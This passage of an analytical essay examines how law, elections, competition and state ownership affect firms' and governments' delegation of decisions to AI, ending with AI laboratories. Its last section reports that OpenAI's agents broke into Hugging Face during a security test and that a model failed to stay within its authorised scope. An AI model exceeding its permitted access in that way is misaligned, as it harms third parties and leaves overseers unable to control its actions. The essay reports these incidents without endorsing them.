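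The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Companies and public bodies may now generally make significant decisions by machine if they tell the people affected, let them contest the result and let them ask for a human. The older restriction survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. People who don't object have mostly lost the protection the old rule gave them. The government said the Act as a whole would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years.

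The British law sets a test that the GDPR leaves to the courts. A decision counts as automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so a clerk's signature without any review should not be enough to avoid the safeguards. Ministers can later define "meaningful" by regulation, and a government in a hurry to automate could define it loosely.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, citing American dominance in AI as a reason to keep regulation light. California passed its firing law nine months later. The law exempts systems that firms need to meet federal requirements for developing defence products, so even a state that openly disagreed with Washington made an exception for military rivalry.

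An autocrat could have loosened such rules almost immediately. The EU took about eight months to go from proposal to law, and the British Parliament passed its changes only after two earlier data bills had failed. Legislatures are slow to loosen rules as well as to adopt them, but these delays lasted months or a few years, not the decades the sceptic has in mind.

### What voters reward and punish

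Elected governments face pressure to automate. In March 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that nobody should spend substantial time on a task that digital tools or AI can do better, faster and to the same standard. His government had estimated that digitising public services could save £45 billion a year. Such savings would help a party that promised better services without higher taxes. But it is hard to name a government that lost an election for automating too slowly, and Starmer had won one less than a year before he spoke.

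Public opinion favours limits on delegating decisions to AI. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2023 found that 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions and 7% supported it. Ambitious politicians notice this opposition. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* describes Newsom as a possible presidential candidate presenting his state as a leader in AI regulation. But people who dislike a practice may not change their vote over it.

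Mark Rutte's party won the Dutch election held two months after his cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. It went from 33 seats to 34, and he stayed prime minister. The Christian Democrats lost four seats and the Socialists five, although their members Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten had done most to expose the affair. The pandemic dominated the campaign, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters had forgiven the government. Omtzigt later founded a party that promised better government. It won 20 of the 150 seats in 2023 and lost them all in 2025.

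Australia's government won re-election in May 2019 while its automated debt scheme, Robodebt, was sending unlawful demands to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The government stopped using the method that November because of a court case.

In both countries judges, journalists and members of parliament did more than elections to stop the practice. They could demand documents, and victims could speak publicly, so this kind of check works best against software that harms identifiable people. A government that automated factory permits would break few of these laws, and a manufacturer who got a permit in twenty minutes would have no reason to complain.

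## State-owned and private firms

Firms provide a cleaner test than governments of whether shelter from competition delays automation, because only some firms face competitors. A state-owned steel mill may be a few miles from a private one that makes the same steel.

Rivals take a slow firm's customers until it shrinks or closes, and the fear of this makes its managers change earlier. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, trace the effect on managers to a conflict with owners, who want profit but can't see everything their managers do. Managers with no rivals may prefer an easy job, or what the economist John Hicks called "a quiet life".

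### Firms that expect a rescue

János Kornai's *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986) describes firms that expect someone else, usually the state, to pay for their losses. The help may come as a subsidy, a tax exemption or a cheap loan. The more likely a manager thinks this help is, the softer his budget constraint and the less he reacts to prices.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a manager's job is worth 10 to him, and that his firm has a 60% chance of failing if he leaves the purchasing department alone but only a 10% chance if he lets an AI system place the orders. Automating would also cause quarrels with his staff, which he would give up 3 to avoid. If the state would never rescue the firm, automating lowers his chance of losing his job by 50 percentage points, which is worth 5 to him, so he does it. If he is 80% sure that the state would rescue the firm, that benefit falls to 1,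 and he leaves the department alone. He won't automate if he thinks the chance of a rescue is above 40%.

Guriev argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* that bureaucrats who supervise a failing state firm would have to admit their failure if they sold it, so they keep subsidizing it and hope that it recovers. The subsidies also give state firms an advantage over private ones, so a private firm could automate, cut its costs and still lose customers to a state firm that sells below cost.

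Even a profitable firm has less reason to change if nobody can enter its market. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 million a year and would earn $12 million with a better process. It would gain $2 million, while a newcomer who used the process to take over the market would gain $12 million. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and the political replacement effect applies similar reasoning to rulers. But a monopolist gains more from the process if a newcomer might get it first. If the two would then share the market at $4 million each, the monopolist would gain $8 million by moving first. A state monopoly that the law protects from newcomers gains only the $2 million.

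### Soviet steel mills

Soviet industry had soft budgets and no competitors. In the 1950s its engineers were among the first to use continuous casting on an industrial scale. The process turns molten steel directly into slabs, which saves the energy needed to reheat ingots. Yet in the late 1980s Soviet mills cast only about 17% of their steel this way, while Japanese mills cast more than 90%. About half of Soviet steel also came from open-hearth furnaces, a nineteenth-century design that Japan had already abandoned.

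In *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976), the American economist Joseph Berliner attributed such delays to the way the state rewarded managers. A manager earned his bonus by meeting an output plan. Installing a new process stopped production for a while, so he could lose that year's bonus, and if the process worked, the planners would raise the next year's target. For both reasons, he might refuse a new machine even if it was free. The factory manager who objected to OGAS because a computer might take away his narrow pipes was in a similar position.

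Soft budgets were only one part of the Soviet system, so its record can't show how much damage they did alone. American steelmakers were private, yet in the late 1980s they cast only about 60% of their steel continuously. They had large old plants and some protection from imports.

### Iron ore from Brazil

Iron ore mines around the Great Lakes of North America lost their protection from foreign competition within a few years. For nearly a century, the high cost of moving ore inland had kept foreign producers from supplying the region's steel mills. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz 2005) cites a 1994 estimate that shipping a ton of ore from Brazil cost $6.50 to Europe and $24.35 to Chicago. When steel production slumped in the early 1980s, the price of ore in Europe fell sharply, and Brazilian producers offered to deliver to Chicago for much less than the local price.

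Output per worker in the American and Canadian mines doubled in a few years, after barely changing for a decade. Schmitz found that most of the gain came from new work rules. Technology hardly changed, and closing the least productive mines made little difference. Before the crisis, union contracts forbade machine operators to do even simple repairs on their own machines. Repair workers fell into nearly 30 classes, each confined to its own tasks, so a machine stood idle until the right person arrived. With a quarter of Minnesota's mines mothballed, the workers accepted looser rules. At the state's largest mine, repair staff dropped from about half of all employees to a quarter.

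Of the studies of competition, this one is the most relevant to delegation. The mines already had the machines, and competition from foreign ore changed who could decide that a machine needed fixing and who could fix it. By analogy, a firm might own an AI system for years and let it settle orders or claims only when a cheaper rival appeared.

Schmitz also describes earlier research, with José Galdón-Sánchez, on mines in other countries. Productivity rose sharply where mines came under severe competitive pressure in the 1980s but changed little in Australia and Brazil, where the pressure was slight or absent. Brazil's largest ore producer was then state-owned and Australia's mines were privately owned, so shelter from competition explains the two countries' slow progress better than ownership does.

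*Competition and Productivity* (Holmes and Schmitz, 2010) reviews many such cases. In many of them, existing plants made a large part of their industry's productivity gains, so competition did more than close the worst plants. According to *Wider Benefits of Competition Policy and Enforcement*, a literature review by the British competition authority (CMA), a competition authority helps most in industries that don't trade across borders, because they face no foreign rivals. Electricity grids, railways and water companies are in that position, and states own many of them.

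### Chinese imports and European computers

The iron ore evidence comes from one industry in one crisis. *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) covers manufacturing in 12 European countries between 1996 and 2007, when imports from China grew quickly in some industries and slowly in others. A rise of ten percentage points in China's share of an industry's imports over five years led to about 3.6% more computers per worker in factories, and about 3.2% more patents and 2.6% higher productivity in firms. Firms with few patents or low productivity shrank and closed faster than advanced ones.

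The effect between imports and domestic technology might run both ways, since Chinese firms find it harder to sell in an industry that is advancing quickly. Bloom and colleagues therefore separately studied clothing and textiles, industries in which Europe removed import quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Using only the import growth linked to the quotas, they estimated that a ten-percentage-point rise in China's share of imports led to about 20% more computers per worker.

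Campbell and Mau have since disputed part of this work. *Trade Induced Technological Change* (Campbell and Mau, 2019) used the same data and found that patents per firm fell by 94% both among the firms most exposed to China and among those not exposed, apparently in part because the data miss many later patents. The link between Chinese imports and patents disappeared when they allowed for how many patents each firm started with. *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”* (Campbell and Mau, 2021) also reported coding errors in one of the original checks. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021) replied that the criticism concerns one of their nine results.

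The result on computers matters most for automation, but it is harder to test. The computer data begin in 2000, so nobody can check whether the exposed factories were already buying computers faster than others. Controlling for each industry's trend halves the estimate, to about 1.7% for a ten-percentage-point rise in China's share.

Bloom and colleagues originally attributed about 14% of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese imports. Even if that estimate is right, most of the upgrading had other causes, and most firms would have bought most of their computers anyway. Competition among European firms, which existed long before this period, may be one of those causes.

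### When competition discourages the laggard

Intense competition can also discourage firms from innovating. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) explains how, using a model of industries in which firms are either level with each other or one step apart.

Suppose that a firm one step ahead earns 10 and the firm behind it earns nothing. If two level firms compete mildly, each earns 5, so moving ahead is worth 5 to a level firm and catching up is worth 5 to a laggard. If level firms compete fiercely, each earns only 1, so moving ahead is worth 9 but catching up is worth just 1, and the laggard gives up. Innovation therefore rises with competition at first, when most industries have level firms, and falls once competition is fierce and most industries have a leader and a discouraged laggard.

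British firms' patents followed this pattern. Griffith and Van Reenen report that they peaked in industries where the margin between price and cost was about 5%. Other researchers found that competition reduced innovation in the United States and raised it in Spain. Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the rise-and-fall pattern has held up reasonably well, though the relationship between competition and innovation is on average more positive than negative.

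The falling half of the curve probably matters less for using AI than for inventing it. A firm that rents an AI system doesn't need years of high profits to pay for research, and a laggard can often buy the same system as the leader. The Spanish researchers also added bankruptcy to the model. A laggard that might close has a reason to catch up even if doing so earns it little, but a soft budget constraint removes that reason.

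### Comparing state-owned and private firms

If state firms can fall behind without serious consequences, they should use less AI than private ones, but a simple comparison could easily show the opposite. China's centrally owned groups include its biggest oil, electricity and telecoms companies, and large firms tend to use more new technology whoever owns them. The invented figures below show how firm size can hide the effect of ownership.

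| Owner | Large firms using AI | Small firms using AI | Share of firms that are large | All firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 45% | 8% | 80% | 38% |
| Private | 50% | 10% | 20% | 18% |

Private firms use AI more than state firms of the same size, yet state firms seem to use it twice as much overall. Differences in industry can also distort the overall comparison, because banks and telecoms companies, which the Chinese state mostly owns, have more work for AI than restaurants do.

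Subsidies also complicate the comparison. In 2014 Dongguan, a factory city in southern China, began helping its manufacturers pay for robots and other machines to replace workers. Many of them were private exporters, which may have bought robots as much because of the subsidies as because of competition. A survey of robots by ownership has to compare firms of the same size, in the same industry and with the same subsidies to reveal much about the effect of ownership.

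AI use is harder to measure than robot use, so researchers who study China's listed companies often count the AI-related words in annual reports. Managers of state firms have a special reason to use those words, because the government that can promote them has told them to adopt AI.

China's reform of its state firms in the late 1990s gives better evidence, because the government changed the budget constraint. Under the slogan "grasp the large, let go of the small", it sold or closed thousands of small state firms and reorganised the big ones as corporations. State firms laid off well over 20 million workers within a few years. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song found in 2015 that output per worker in the surviving state firms caught up with that in private firms, while their returns on capital stayed lower. Part of this gain came from closing the worst firms. But the reform also shows that a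 state can force its own firms to become leaner when it chooses to, and that those firms can still have access to cheap capital afterwards.

### Orders from the owner

A state that owns a firm can tell it to adopt AI. In February 2024 the commission that supervises China's centrally owned companies told them to speed up their work on AI. A year later, months before the government's "AI Plus" plan, it held a meeting to extend the campaign. By one count in the Chinese press, nearly half of the roughly 100 central groups had installed DeepSeek's models by late February 2025. As with the city governments, the count doesn't show whether the models make any decisions.

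The commission also grades these companies every year, and since 2021 its measures have included output per worker as well as profit. The grading puts some of the pressure on sheltered managers that competitors would, although managers can sometimes persuade the commission to be lenient.

Beijing also expects state firms to avoid mass layoffs and to hire graduates when private employers won't, which conflicts with the demand to raise output per worker. Suppose a company with 100,000 employees must raise output per worker by 5% while its output stays flat. It would then need about 4,800 fewer people. If 3,000 retire each year and it replaces none, the reduction takes about a year and a half. If it must also hire 2,000 graduates a year, the reduction takes nearly five years. During that time, some of the surplus staff could check what the AI system proposes. Protecting jobs may thus leave a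 state firm better able to keep real authority, even when it uses as much AI as a private firm.

Dismissal rules restrain private firms too. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer switched to AI and dismissed him. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a major change in circumstances, but the arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that this provision did not apply because the company had chosen to adopt AI in order to compete. A court in Hangzhou later sided with an employee whose company dismissed him after AI took over his work and he refused a lower-paid post.

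These rulings make replacing people with AI more expensive, but not unprofitable. Severance in China is normally a month's pay for each year worked, and an unlawful dismissal doubles it. A worker on 10,000 yuan a month who is unlawfully dismissed after ten years would get 200,000 yuan. If the AI system saves the firm 8,000 yuan a month, the firm recovers the payment in 25 months. The worker can ask for his job back instead of the money, which is a bigger obstacle to replacing him. Neither ruling prevents a firm from letting AI make the decisions while the employee does something else.

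### An AI system on the board

In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds Kazakhstan's stakes in its national oil, uranium and railway companies, gave an AI system called SKAI a voting seat on its board. IHC, a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, had appointed a non-voting AI observer to its board in 2024. Both companies have close ties to their countries' rulers, and neither faced a competitor whose board was already automated. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, had announced a ministry for AI only weeks before SKAI's appointment, so political fashion explains the appointment better than market pressure does.

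SKAI has a formal right to vote but probably little real authority. On a board of nine, for example, its vote would decide a question only when the other eight members split evenly. That would happen 27% of the time if they voted at random, but far less often in practice, because directors usually agree before they vote. SKAI would gain more influence by writing the summaries that the other directors read, which it could do without voting rights.

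### The AI laboratories

The companies that build the most advanced AI compete over it harder than almost anyone, and they delegate a great deal of work to it. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision as of August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* an "automated research intern" that can do a few days' work under human direction, and added that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to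 eight hours.

Competition also weakened Anthropic's commitment to pause AI development. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Even so, several laboratories did pause that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then suspended some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. After further incidents in September,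 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A laboratory can afford such a pause because its existing models keep bringing in revenue. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, or about $1.5 billion a fortnight. At the end of September, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. If the report is right, OpenAI did not expect the pauses to frighten investors. A company with little cash and no product on sale would have found it much harder to pause.

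The pauses also followed accidents that brought investigations, so they don't show that a laboratory would stop out of caution alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry should coordinate its pace, which suggests that a laboratory stopping by itself would be at a disadvantage. The laboratories paused training and releases but kept relying on AI for research. Anthropic's figure of 26% is for August, the month it disclosed its own pause.

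Despite market pressure, these firms could therefore stop for weeks, and one could give up a release, but this is weak evidence about whether they could stop for years. Their rivals did not wait. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced its next leading model on 30 September, two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved its own.
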